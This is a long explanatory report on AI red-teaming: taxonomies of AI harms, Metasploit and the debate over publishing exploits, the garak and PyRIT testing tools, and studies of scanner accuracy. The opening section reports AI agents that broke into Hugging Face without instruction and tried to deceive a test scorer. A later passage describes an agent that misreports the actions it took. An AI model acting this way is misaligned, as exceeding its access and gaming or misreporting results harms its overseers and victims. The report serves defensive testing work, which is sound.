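AI 100-2 is a poor fit for the break-in because it classifies attacks on AI systems, and here the AI systems were the attackers. A defender could use ATT&CK to describe how the agents got in, but would still need somewhere to record that no person had told them to do it. OWASP's list for agents is a closer fit because it includes an entry for Rogue Agents.

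AILuminate covers this case no better. Breaking into a computer would fall under its category of nonviolent crimes, but the benchmark tests what a chatbot writes in reply to a prompt. Each message the agents wrote might have seemed harmless, because the damage came from what they did together.

| Scheme | Dangerous diet | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Out of scope, because there is no attacker | No clear entry for AI agents as attackers |
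| AILuminate | Specialised advice (health) | Nonviolent crimes at best, and the test would not detect it |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Confabulation, or Human-AI Configuration if the user relied on the chatbot too much | Information Security |
| Microsoft's scheme | Fits: an ordinary user, an ordinary question and an injury | Impact is clear, but the actor is not a person |

AI 600-1 covers both events, mainly because its categories are broad. Its "Information Security" category, for example, would apply equally to a stolen password.

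The break-in also raises a problem with classifying attacks by the attacker's goal. Investigators can often infer what a human thief wanted from what the thief took. Early accounts of this case, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as wanting to steal the test solutions. The later investigation put more weight on their efforts to deceive the scorer. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and find out what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Neither AI 100-2 nor AILuminate has a way to record these findings.

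### One list or two?

Supporters of a combined list can point out that security flaws and harms often occur together. A jailbreak matters because of what the model then says, and a privacy breach because of whose data gets out. If a company gives the two lists to separate teams, each team may leave the difficult cases to the other. The security team's list has no entry for the kidney patient, and the content team may never test what happens when the chatbot reads a malicious web page.

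Separate lists also make it harder to compare testers, because how much their findings overlap depends on whether they file them by cause or by damage, as with the law firm's email. Either choice can mislead a client. Suppose tester A translates requests into Gujarati and gets advice on joining a terrorist group and on committing fraud, while tester B uses the same trick to get instructions for a chemical weapon. If they file by technique, they have found the same flaw, and the client may not learn that the model will help with a chemical weapon. If they file by hazard, they have found three flaws with none in common, and the client may pay for three repairs when one would do.

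Combining the lists requires many more prompts, though. AI 100-2 names eight techniques for writing jailbreaks by hand, and AILuminate has 12 hazards, which makes 96 combinations. At 50 prompts for each, testers would need 4,800 prompts for one model in one language, and that would not include any tests of agents. In practice, they would have to leave out some combinations and say which ones.

There is also a good argument for keeping the lists apart, because the two kinds of finding need different scorers. The Comet testers could tell whether their attack had worked by checking their server for the Gmail messages. Harm is often a matter of opinion, and *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the decision about what counts as a harm "deeply subjective". At one public contest, judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. A single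 success rate covering stolen files and offensive replies would mix facts anyone can check with judgements another panel might reverse.

Lists of harmful content are also more exposed to politics than lists of security flaws. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for red-teaming much like the Arlington exercise. It also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) from its risk framework. One participant suspected that hostility to DEI was why the Arlington report was suppressed. If so, findings about leaked personal data and help with cyberattacks went unpublished because they were in the same report as findings on a disputed subject. A separate security report might have had a better chance of being published.

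These arguments support keeping two lists but a single record for each finding. Specialists could revise the attack names and the harm categories separately, and testers would enter a label from each list where one applied, as Microsoft's scheme allows. The kidney patient's case would have a harm label and "no attacker", which is more informative than a blank space. For cases like the Hugging Face break-in, the record would also need to allow an AI system to be listed as the actor, and to separate what it did from what investigators think it was trying to achieve.

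## Metasploit and the public release of attack tools

Testers need a way to carry out attacks as well as shared names and records to describe them. Penetration testers gained a shared tool for this in 2003, when H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working attacks on known software flaws.

People were arguing about whether to publish such tools before Metasploit. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networked computers for weaknesses and explained each one in a tutorial. It drew threats from the US Department of Justice. Unlike SATAN, Metasploit could also exploit weaknesses.

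### Exploits and payloads

In *Metasploit and Money* (2010), Moore describes how Metasploit began. In 2003 he was a penetration tester at a small consulting firm, where the team relied on many public and semi-underground tools. Three attempts to organize the exploits had not worked, and management would not allow time for a better solution. Moore wrote one in his free time, at first as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons.

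An exploit is code that uses a flaw to get into a system, and a payload is the code that runs after the exploit works, for example to give the tester a command line. Public exploits of the time usually had an old payload built in. Many were written for one exact version of the target and left out basic facts, such as how much space the flaw allowed for a payload. A tester whose client ran a slightly different version could rarely adapt the code without first building a copy of the client's system.

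Metasploit put exploits and payloads into separate modules. The tester picks an exploit, specifies the target and its version, and then chooses a payload. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, which allowed at most 19 × 27 = 513 combinations. The real number was smaller, because a payload written for Windows is useless on Linux and some flaws leave room for only a short payload. But anyone who wrote a new payload improved every compatible exploit already in the collection.

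Version 1.0 of Metasploit had 11 exploits, and most people who commented on it told Moore that it was a terrible idea or badly made. Someone known as spoonm sent a particularly nasty email and later became the project's second developer. Critics of version 2.0 called it a tool for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they could not write themselves. In an interview for Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalled that many people had thought the tool unsafe to use and doubted that it should be legal.

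Rapid7, a security company, bought the project's name, web domains and copyrights in October 2009. It agreed to pay five full-time developers, and Moore promised that the core software would stay free, according to Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit*. Some volunteers disliked working on a corporation's product, but Rapid7 (2014) reported that the number of code contributors grew from 17 in 2009 to about 150 in 2014. Rapid7 still maintains Metasploit and released a new version in November 2026.

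### What testers gained

With a module, a tester could show a client that a flaw mattered by exploiting it to open a command line on, for example, an old server. This was harder to dismiss as theoretical than a scanner's warning about the same server. After the repair, the client's staff could run the same module to check that it failed.

Modules also make testers' findings more consistent for the flaws they cover. Two testers who run the same module against the same unpatched server will normally both get in. But most flaws have no module. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, counted 1,905 flaws with a Metasploit module among the 192,035 published by the end of 2022, or about 1%. Testers have to find other ways to exploit the rest, as well as any flaws in a client's own software, which public modules don't cover.

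Newcomers could learn how exploits were built by reading the modules. Contributors learned more directly, because Moore's core team usually rewrote their first two or three modules completely and left the contributors' names on them. The library also reduced the effort of routine work. Before it existed, consulting firms each maintained their own scripts, and Moore's team had never had time to build anything lasting.

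### The argument over release

Critics of public exploits say that releasing them gives attacks to people who lack the skill to write their own. Advocates reply that capable attackers already have their own exploits, and that system owners put off patching until somebody proves the danger. SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows* lists among the advocates' arguments that public exploits help penetration testers and give owners an incentive to patch.

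Defenders can also use a published exploit to write rules that detect the attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 flaws, 37 of which had a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, an exploit was public before the first rule appeared, by a median of 22 days. Rule-writers could therefore work from the exploit code, but attackers could also use it before a rule was available.

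A patch shows attackers where to look, so withholding exploit code does not keep a flaw secret. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks on a previously unknown flaw spiked when a company patched it, then gradually declined. Attacks on secret flaws had been rising slowly before publication, which supports the advocates' claim that some attackers already know about them.

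Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found one for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws (4.2%) over six years. The median time for an exploit to appear was two days, but a minority of late exploits raised the mean to 91 days.

### What researchers measured

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for Metasploit's users. They had almost four years of records from about 50 honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks) in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against a honeypot in their laboratory, saved about 4,000 traces and searched the records for similar traces.

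Attacks peaked the day after an exploit's release and faded within a day or two. The researchers had expected amateurs to spread the news gradually, but concluded that well-organised groups were watching for new releases. Some attacks began shortly before the official release. The total number of attacks was small. The researchers also kept only groups of traces whose busiest day fell within five days of a release, so they were bound to find a peak in that window, though not necessarily on the day after release.

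Later researchers had far more data. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw. For the first version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) followed flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 for a year each. They separated proofs of concept, which demonstrate a flaw, from "weaponised" exploits in Metasploit and two similar tools.

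| Group of flaws | Number | Exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With a published proof of concept | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With a weaponised exploit | 283 | 37.1% |

Flaws with a weaponised exploit were ten times as likely as the average flaw to be attacked. The same figures also support the other side, because they imply that about 365 of the 921 exploited flaws had a proof of concept and 105 had a weaponised exploit. Even if no flaw had both, 451 (49%) had neither. The study took its proofs of concept only from a database called Exploit-DB, so some of these flaws may have had code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

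The 2023 version of EPSS predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days. In the month used to test it, attackers exploited 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module, but these made up only 14.9% of all the flaws they exploited. A company that fixed only the flaws with Metasploit modules would have used its time well but missed most of the flaws attackers were exploiting.

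*Expected Exploitability* (2021) reports that Allodi and Massacci judged the publication of a proof of concept in Exploit-DB not to be a good indicator of real attacks. This is compatible with the EPSS figures, in which five out of six flaws with a proof of concept had no recorded attack within a year.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, volume 7, tests the advocates' arguments most directly. The Cyentia Institute analysed flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organisations and attack records from Kenna and the security company Fortinet. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when it came out after. Owners also took longer to repair the flaws, with a mean of 63 days when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch did, and detection rules were slower to appear. Among flaws that attackers exploited,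 those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without.

Kenna, which sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, concluded that releasing exploit code early harms defenders. The evidence on repair times seriously weakens the claim that system owners need a public exploit to prompt them to patch. It supports delaying publication until a patch exists more than it supports never publishing, because the main comparison was between code released before the patch and code released after it.

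### Why correlation does not settle cause

Attackers and exploit writers would tend to choose the same targets even if neither influenced the other. Suppose popular software has 100 flaws, obscure software has 1,000, and publishing exploit code has no effect on attackers.

| Software | Flaws with code | Of these, attacked | Flaws without code | Of these, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
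| Obscure | 100 | 2 | 900 | 18 |
| Total | 150 | 27 (18%) | 950 | 43 (4.5%) |

Within each kind of software, code makes no difference. In the totals, flaws with code are four times as likely to come under attack.

In the 2019 study, Jacobs and colleagues allowed for some of this with a regression that included the software's maker and the type of flaw. A weaponised exploit still multiplied the odds of attack by e^2.00, or about 7.4, and a proof of concept by e^1.50, or about 4.5. For a flaw with a 2% chance of attack, a factor of 7.4 would raise the chance to about 13%. But the model could not include everything that makes a flaw attractive, such as how many valuable companies run the software. Its coefficients can help defenders decide what to repair, but an exploit writer cannot use them to work out how many attacks a release will cause.

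Attacks can also come first, with researchers writing exploits for flaws because attackers are using them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that attackers were already using 25% to 57% of exploited flaws when the flaws became public, depending on the group of companies. Code published later cannot have caused those first attacks. Kenna's analysts said they had ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but they tested only faster repair and faster detection, not whether attackers had wanted those flaws more from the start.

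Measurement may exaggerate the link as well. The sensors behind EPSS mostly detect attacks that someone has written a rule for, and a public exploit makes that rule easier to write. They also cannot distinguish a criminal from a researcher or penetration tester running the same module. Jacobs and colleagues doubted that such harmless activity was a large share of the total, but had no reliable way to estimate it.

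Mosk's study comes closer to an experiment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The companies then disclosed many more flaws. Compared with other large companies outside China, the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, but the number that attackers exploited within three months did not change significantly. Attacks apparently need not rise in proportion to public exploit code. However, attackers had not been using these flaws before, and Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks but, because exploitation is so rare, not a moderate increase.

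### From exploit modules to stored prompts

AI red-teamers now also share attacks through tools such as garak and PyRIT. One person can write a stored prompt and many can run it, as with an exploit module, but the prompt is much weaker proof of a vulnerability.

| | Exploit module | Stored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A named version of a program | A model that its developer may retrain |
| Repeated runs | Usually give the same result | May succeed once and fail the next time |
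| Sign of success | The tester gains access | Often a scorer's judgement of the reply |
| After a repair | Fails on repaired systems | May work less often, or only with new wording |

An exploit can also fail on a system that has the flaw, but usually for a reason that a tester can track down, such as a different software version. A prompt may fail simply by chance, as in Singapore's contest.

Sharing a prompt therefore does less to make testers agree. Suppose a prompt works 10% of the time and two testers each send it to the same model ten times, with each attempt independent of the others. Each tester has a 65% chance of at least one success. The chance that exactly one of them succeeds is

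2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.45

so in nearly half of such cases one tester would report a flaw and the other would not. If the prompt worked only 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. A shared library of prompts has to specify the number of attempts, the model's version and settings, and the scorer, or its users will not be running the same test.

When a module fails against a patched server, the owner has normally removed the flaw it used. But a retrained model that refuses a stored prompt may have learned to refuse only that wording, and may still comply with a paraphrase. This is especially likely with a published prompt, because the developer can train the model on it. Old prompts still serve as regression tests, but a low success rate on them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

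The argument over release also changes for AI models. A company that runs its own model can change it for every user at once, so a red-teamer can show it the attack privately, and there is less need for a public demonstration to make thousands of owners act. The developer cannot fix copies that users have downloaded, and a published prompt may keep working on them for years. The claim that attackers already have the attack is stronger for simple jailbreaks, which anyone can write in ordinary language, than for prompts that took an expert weeks to find.

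The evidence from Metasploit cannot show how much harm a prompt library does. EPSS relies on public ID numbers for flaws and on sensors that recognise attempts to exploit them, but chatbot misuse happens in private conversations, and a reworded jailbreak may look like a new one. To repeat the EPSS studies for prompts, researchers would need AI companies' logs from before and after a prompt was published, and a way to recognise its variants.

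## garak and PyRIT, two open tools for testing language models

garak and PyRIT are free programs that send attacks to an AI system, score its replies and keep a record of the exchange. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, backs garak, and Microsoft's AI red team develops PyRIT. garak is a scanner, which runs a prepared set of attacks and reports how often they worked. PyRIT began as a toolkit, a collection of parts from which testers build their own attacks.

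Both tools can record what a second tester would need to repeat a test, such as the exact prompts and the scorer. However, two studies found that scanners' scorers often misjudge whether an attack has succeeded.

### A garak run, step by step

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled the tool on Nmap, a program that sends data to the computers on a network and analyses their responses. garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses the replies. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* also compares it to Metasploit. A run goes as follows:

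1. The tester names a target, which may be a bare model or a full application with its own tools and safeguards. A component called a generator connects garak to it.
2. The tester chooses some probes or lets garak run every active one.
3. Each probe sends its prompts through the generator, by default five times each. An optional component, a buff, can first paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts.
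4. One or more detectors, garak's scorers, check each reply for the failure that the probe was meant to produce. A reply that shows the failure is a "hit".
5. garak writes a full log of the run, a separate list of the hits and a summary that opens in a web browser.

garak's *Reading the results* follows a harmless probe, lmrc.Profanity, through a run from July 2023. The target was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The probe collected 20 replies, and several detectors searched them for different kinds of offensive words. The detector for insults that refer to animals found none, so GPT-2 passed that check. The detector for insults about mental disability found three, which gave a failure rate of

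3 / 20 = 15%

The scan took 12 seconds. The detectors looked for different words in the same replies, so their results, 0% and 15%, don't conflict. Anyone who quotes a profanity rate from this run needs to name the detector.

Twenty replies are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval around 15% would run from about 5% to 36%. According to garak's *Reporting*, current versions of garak calculate such intervals by default, but only for samples of at least 30.

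garak's developers think that a plain success rate understates the danger, because an attacker can keep trying. The tool therefore also reports hit@k, its version of the pass@k measure in OWASP's draft manual. If n replies to a prompt include c hits, then

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. For a prompt with one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and hit@5 is 100%.

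The current version of garak in early December 2026 was 0.18.0. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* dates the three previous versions to May, August and September. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data, false statements, abusive content and requests for malware. Newer groups of probes test agents, images and audio. Each probe has tags linking it to other catalogues, including the OWASP list for language models, so a tester can run all the probes for one OWASP entry.

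garak's default number of replies per prompt has also changed. In December 2024 it was ten, according to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's page. A client who repeats a scan from that time with the default settings will now get five.

### From failure rates to grades

A 15% failure rate may be alarming on one probe and ordinary on another, so garak gives each result two grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The absolute grade depends on the pass rate, the share of replies without a hit. The relative grade compares that pass rate with those of a reference group of other models.

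According to garak's *Calibration*, the developers look for fairly recent models of various sizes, take no more than two from one provider, and prefer models whose files anyone can download. The comparison uses a Z-score:

Z = (target's pass rate − group's average pass rate) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's results vary. Suppose the reference models pass 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the target passes 60% of the time. Its Z-score is +2, which is much better than average, but it still fails 40% of the time. garak keeps the lower of the two grades, so a target with a poor result can't get a high grade just because the reference models did worse.

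garak can also combine the grades into one overall score. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains that the calculation uses only the two most important tiers of probes. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier, which gives low grades extra weight, and counts the first tier twice. If the first tier has grades of 5, 5 and 2, its harmonic mean is

3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) ≈ 3.33

while an ordinary average would be 4. If the second tier has two grades of 4, the overall score is

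(2 × 3.33 + 4) / 3 ≈ 3.6

The developers advise using this number only when someone insists on a single figure. They call relying on it instead of the full results "a security risk - without exceptions". They intend scores to change between versions, and expect the same model to do worse on a later version. A company's score can drop from 3.9 to 3.4 after it upgrades garak, even if its own system hasn't changed. garak prints a checksum, a short code calculated from the run, and scores with different checksums are not comparable.

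The developers also make limited claims for the underlying rates. In garak's undated *FAQ*, the answer to whether the results have scientific validity is "No", because scores from different probes share no common scale. The Z-scores partly address this by showing how far a model is from its competitors on each probe, but they don't show which failure would do more damage.

### How an operator directs PyRIT

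PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) has parts similar to garak's, but the tester, whom Microsoft calls the operator, chooses how to combine them. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a shop's support assistant will reveal a dummy discount code it has been instructed to keep secret.

| Part of PyRIT | What it does | In the shop test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Connects PyRIT to the system under test | The support assistant |
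| Dataset | Holds prompts, templates or objectives | "Obtain the discount code" |
| Attack | Decides what to send and when to stop | A conversation of up to ten turns |
| Converter | Changes the form of a prompt | Translation into French |
| Scorer | Judges the reply | Checks whether the code appears |
| Memory | Stores conversations and scores | A database that the operator can search |

In a single-turn attack, PyRIT sends a prompt and scores the reply. In a multi-turn attack, another language model usually plays the attacker and writes a message to pursue the objective. A converter may translate or otherwise change the message before the target replies. If the scorer finds no discount code in the reply, the attacking model gets this feedback and tries again. The loop ends when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches its limit.

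So the scorer affects the attack as well as the count. If it wrongly reports success on the second turn, PyRIT stops and never sends the third message, which might have worked. If it misses a real success, PyRIT keeps attacking a system that has already failed. A researcher can apply a different scorer to stored garak replies and recalculate the rate, but in a multi-turn attack, a different scorer might have produced a different conversation.

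The discount code is easy to score because PyRIT can search for an exact string. Deciding whether a reply is dangerous or degrading takes judgement, and PyRIT can use a language model for this, scoring the reply either as true or false or on a scale. The operator has to choose that model and write its instructions.

Microsoft (2024) stressed that the security professional stays in control of the strategy. The professional supplies the first prompts and investigates the "hot spots" that PyRIT finds. Microsoft presented the tool as a supplement to manual testing, which testers still need for finding blind spots.

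### From scripts to a hosted service

PyRIT started as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote in 2022, when it began testing generative AI. The team already had an automated tool, Counterfit, but had built it for older kinds of machine learning. Testers added features to the scripts as they met new systems and risks, and Microsoft released PyRIT publicly in February 2024. In one test of a Copilot assistant, the team used it to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the replies in hours instead of weeks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that PyRIT moved the team from fully manual probing to work supported by automation.

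PyRIT was at version 0.11.0 in February 2026, according to Cankurt's *PyRIT*. Version 1.0 followed later that year, and by early December the current release was 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes three ways to use the tool: a Python framework, a graphical interface called CoPyRIT for manual testing, and a command-line scanner. The scanner is now the primary way to run assessments, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*. It runs scenarios, which are reusable packages of attacks, datasets and scorers.

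Microsoft also built PyRIT into a hosted service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, so customers don't have to install or assemble the toolkit. It opened a public preview in April 2025 (Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025)). In November, Microsoft (2025) added tests for agents and a form for starting a run without writing code.

One of these tests checks whether an agent leaks sensitive data. The service gives the agent simulated tools containing made-up records, asks for the data directly or indirectly, and scans the output for anything formatted like sensitive data, such as a bank account number. It counts numbers the agent invented as well as numbers it copied from a record. This is cautious, but a client who reads the result as a count of real leaks will overestimate them.

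Another test looks for prohibited actions, such as changing a password without approval. The service drafts the list of prohibited actions, and a person at the client company must confirm or edit it before the run. Two companies with identical agents could get different results because they prohibit different things.

### What PyRIT can't see an agent do

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* assessed PyRIT against the alliance's guide to testing AI agents, written with OWASP AI Exchange. It rated PyRIT highly for sending prompts, holding multi-turn conversations, scoring and logging. It rated support for testing an agent's answers to hostile prompts at 80%, but support for checking what the agent does at 40%. The percentages are the assessors' ratings of PyRIT's features, not the share of attacks it detected.

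The rating is low because PyRIT, by default, reads the text of the agent's reply and does not record which tools the agent used. Suppose a tester asks an agent to delete a customer's record, and the agent deletes it but replies that it isn't allowed to. A scorer that reads only the reply will record a refusal. If the agent replies "Done" but has no access to the database, the same scorer may record a successful attack. The Comet testers avoided this problem by checking their own server.

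The alliance also said that PyRIT did not track an agent's internal state, such as what it had stored in memory, or test several agents working together. It could run a long conversation but had no built-in way to detect a gradual change in behaviour. To cover these cases, a tester would have to connect PyRIT to the agent's logs or to a simulated environment.

The assessment also found that PyRIT relied heavily on expert users, who had to set objectives, update prompts and find an attacking model that would write hostile messages, since many models refuse. The alliance warned that beginners might find the options daunting, and that PyRIT had no official curated library of attack patterns.

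Some of this criticism may apply mainly to older versions. The assessors refer to "orchestrators" and a DuckDB database, while Microsoft's current guide lists "attacks" and describes storing results in SQLite or Azure SQL. Packaged scenarios now spare newcomers some of the setup, and Microsoft's hosted service was already checking tool outputs in 2025. The basic problem remains for anyone who connects the toolkit to an agent and scores only what the agent writes.

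### A fixed set of attacks or an operator's choices

Two testers who run the same version of garak with the same settings start with largely the same attacks and scorers. If their attack success rates differ, the likely cause is chance or a change in the model. Some probes adapt to the target's replies, so the two runs may differ, but the testers' skill has little influence once a run begins.

With PyRIT's framework, skill and taste matter much more. Even the choice of converters gives an operator many options. Ten converters, used singly or in ordered pairs, turn one prompt into

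1 + 10 + 10 × 9 = 101

versions, counting the original. Order matters because translating a sentence and then encoding it gives a different result from encoding it and then translating it. The operator also chooses the objective, the attacking model, the number of turns and the scorer. Two experts could spend a week with PyRIT on the same assistant and have few prompts in common.

Two people who run the same garak scan are therefore not independent in the capture-recapture sense, so high overlap between their findings is weak evidence that few flaws remain. Overlap between two PyRIT operators is stronger evidence because they work more independently, but a client will find it harder to tell whether either operator tested thoroughly.

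The difference between the tools has narrowed now that PyRIT has a scanner and garak has adaptive probes. A client who reads that a supplier "used PyRIT" can't tell whether the supplier ran a packaged scenario or built an attack for the system being tested. The supplier can show which it did by handing over the configuration and the stored conversations.

### Four scanners in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Fujitsu researchers Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) made what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of such tools. They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, which specialises in insecure code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four language models, then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to see how often each tool's scorer was right.

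All four tools included attacks that the researchers classed as jailbreaks. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the tools reported the following results for them.

| Scanner | Prompts | Reported success rate | Estimated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

garak's report suggested that GPT-4o was easy to jailbreak, while Giskard's suggested that it was fairly resistant. Most of the gap probably comes from the tools sending different prompts under the same heading, and some of it comes from their scorers. The researchers found that, in the worst case, garak misclassified 37% of attacks.

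The errors had varied causes. One of garak's detectors searched for a certain name followed by a colon, and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon. A language model scoring for PyRIT identified harmful information in a reply, but recorded a refusal because another part of the reply contained one. On average, the tools that used language models to score replies were more reliable than those that matched words.

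Brokman and colleagues proposed minimum standards for scorers. A scanner would not count as covering a type of attack if its scorer fell below a set accuracy for that type, however many prompts the scanner had. This is stricter than the standard vendors used for ATT&CK, where a single rule was enough to count as coverage.

These figures are out of date, because the study used garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2 and both tools have changed a great deal since. The study also ran PyRIT largely automatically, without the expert operator Microsoft designed it for, and the multi-turn test of PyRIT had only 20 prompts.

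### When two scorers read the same replies

Two of Brokman's co-authors joined a follow-up study at Fujitsu, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), which isolated the effect of the scorer. The team ran 25 categories of attack from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using up to 100 prompts per category and running each scan three times. Two scorers then judged the same stored replies, so neither the attacks nor the models' behaviour could explain a difference between their verdicts.

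The first scorer was garak's own default detector for each category. Of garak's built-in detectors, 82% follow rules, for instance by searching for words that usually signal a refusal. The second was a language model, Grok-4.1, with general instructions for judging whether an attack had worked. For each category, the researchers calculated

disagreement = replies that the two scorers labelled differently / all replies

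They flagged a category as unstable if the scorers disagreed on more than 5% of the replies. Of the 25 categories, 22 were unstable, and in six the scorers disagreed on more than half the replies. The lowest disagreement rate was 1.3%, in a category that tests whether a model will continue a phrase with an undesirable word. The highest was 97%, in the Misleading category, which tests whether a model will support false claims.

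In an invented example, a probe is designed to get a model to agree that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The first scorer counts the attack as successful unless the reply contains the words "not true". The second evaluates the reply's meaning.

| Reply | Word rule | Judge of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it stands in Paris." | Success | Failure |
| "That is not true. It is in Paris." | Failure | Failure |
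| "Yes, it is in Rome." | Success | Success |
| "You may be thinking of another tower. This one is in Paris." | Success | Failure |
| "It is not true that it is in Paris. It is in Rome." | Failure | Success |
| Success rate | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but one report would give a success rate of 60% and the other 40%. The two scorers score three of the five replies differently, but the rates differ by only 20 percentage points because some of the differences cancel out. Two scorers could even produce identical rates while scoring most of the replies differently. A client who compared only the totals would not notice, and the developers would then repair the wrong failures.

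Because disagreement between the scorers doesn't show which is right, Erez and colleagues used a third scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they call the verifier. It received the aim of each probe, the prompt and the reply, and followed a short procedure without seeing the other scorers' labels. In the next table, the verifier's label counts as correct.

| Category | garak's default scorer correct | Grok-4.1 correct |
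|---|---|---|
| Misleading: supporting false claims | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen: writing malware | 21% | 95% |
| Topic: discussing controversial subjects | 51% | 60% |
| Leak Replay: repeating training data | 88% | 79% |
| AV Spam Scanning: printing strings that security filters recognise | 100% | 98% |
| Average of the 22 unstable categories | 72% | 89% |

A coin toss would be right about half the time, so random error can't explain an accuracy of 2%. garak's detector and the verifier must have applied nearly opposite rules to most of these replies. Three categories, the first two in the table and one named Divergence, account for about 60% of the improvement from 72% to 89%. In the other 19, the average rose from about 81% to about 88%, so most of garak's detectors were much more accurate than the worst examples.

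The default scorer in garak did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including Leak Replay and AV Spam Scanning, where success means producing particular text. A program that searches for that text is well suited to scoring these tests, while a language model may give credit for an answer that is only close.

Erez and colleagues report that success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the scorer. This figure comes from comparing Grok-4.1 with the verifier and does not involve garak's detectors. The researchers added the share of replies on which the two models disagreed to Grok-4.1's success rate to get the top of the range, and subtracted it to get the bottom. If the disagreements partly cancel, as in the Eiffel Tower example, the actual shift is smaller. But the study's accuracy figures imply a range of about 40 points for Topic, so 33 isn't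 a firm upper limit.

### Replacing only the scorers that need it

The researchers recommend finding the categories where scorers disagree, checking both scorers against a verifier, and paying for a language model only where it helps. Replacing garak's detectors in the few categories with the largest gains raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% and added $0.15 to a scan. Replacing more of them raised accuracy to 88.6% for an extra $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when Grok-4.1 scored everything, which added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14.

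The early replacements are clearly worthwhile. The case for stopping at exactly 17 is much weaker, because the researchers used the same replies to choose the order of replacement and to measure the result, and the difference between 89.9% and 89.3% is tiny. A majority vote of three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

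The remedy depends on the verifier, which is itself a language model. One of the researchers checked it by labelling 200 replies by hand, and agreed with it on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the verifier marked a success and the researcher did not, mostly because the attack required an exact output and the model had produced only part of it. A larger check by several people from outside the team would be more convincing, especially since the verifier and Grok-4.1 both judged replies by meaning and so might share mistakes that a word rule would not make.

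The study also has less data than it appears to. Erez and colleagues report 23,000 scored replies, but an appendix lists a maximum of 1,800 per scan, or 16,200 over nine scans. They set the models to answer with almost no random variation, so the three runs of each scan must have produced many near-identical replies. That setting was right for isolating the scorer, and disagreement on more than half the replies in six categories is far too large to be sampling error. It is uncertain how well the figures apply to garak 0.18.0, because developers may have changed the detectors since.

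garak's developers now test detectors against replies that people and language models have labelled. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported hits that are real) with recall (the share of real hits that the detector reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

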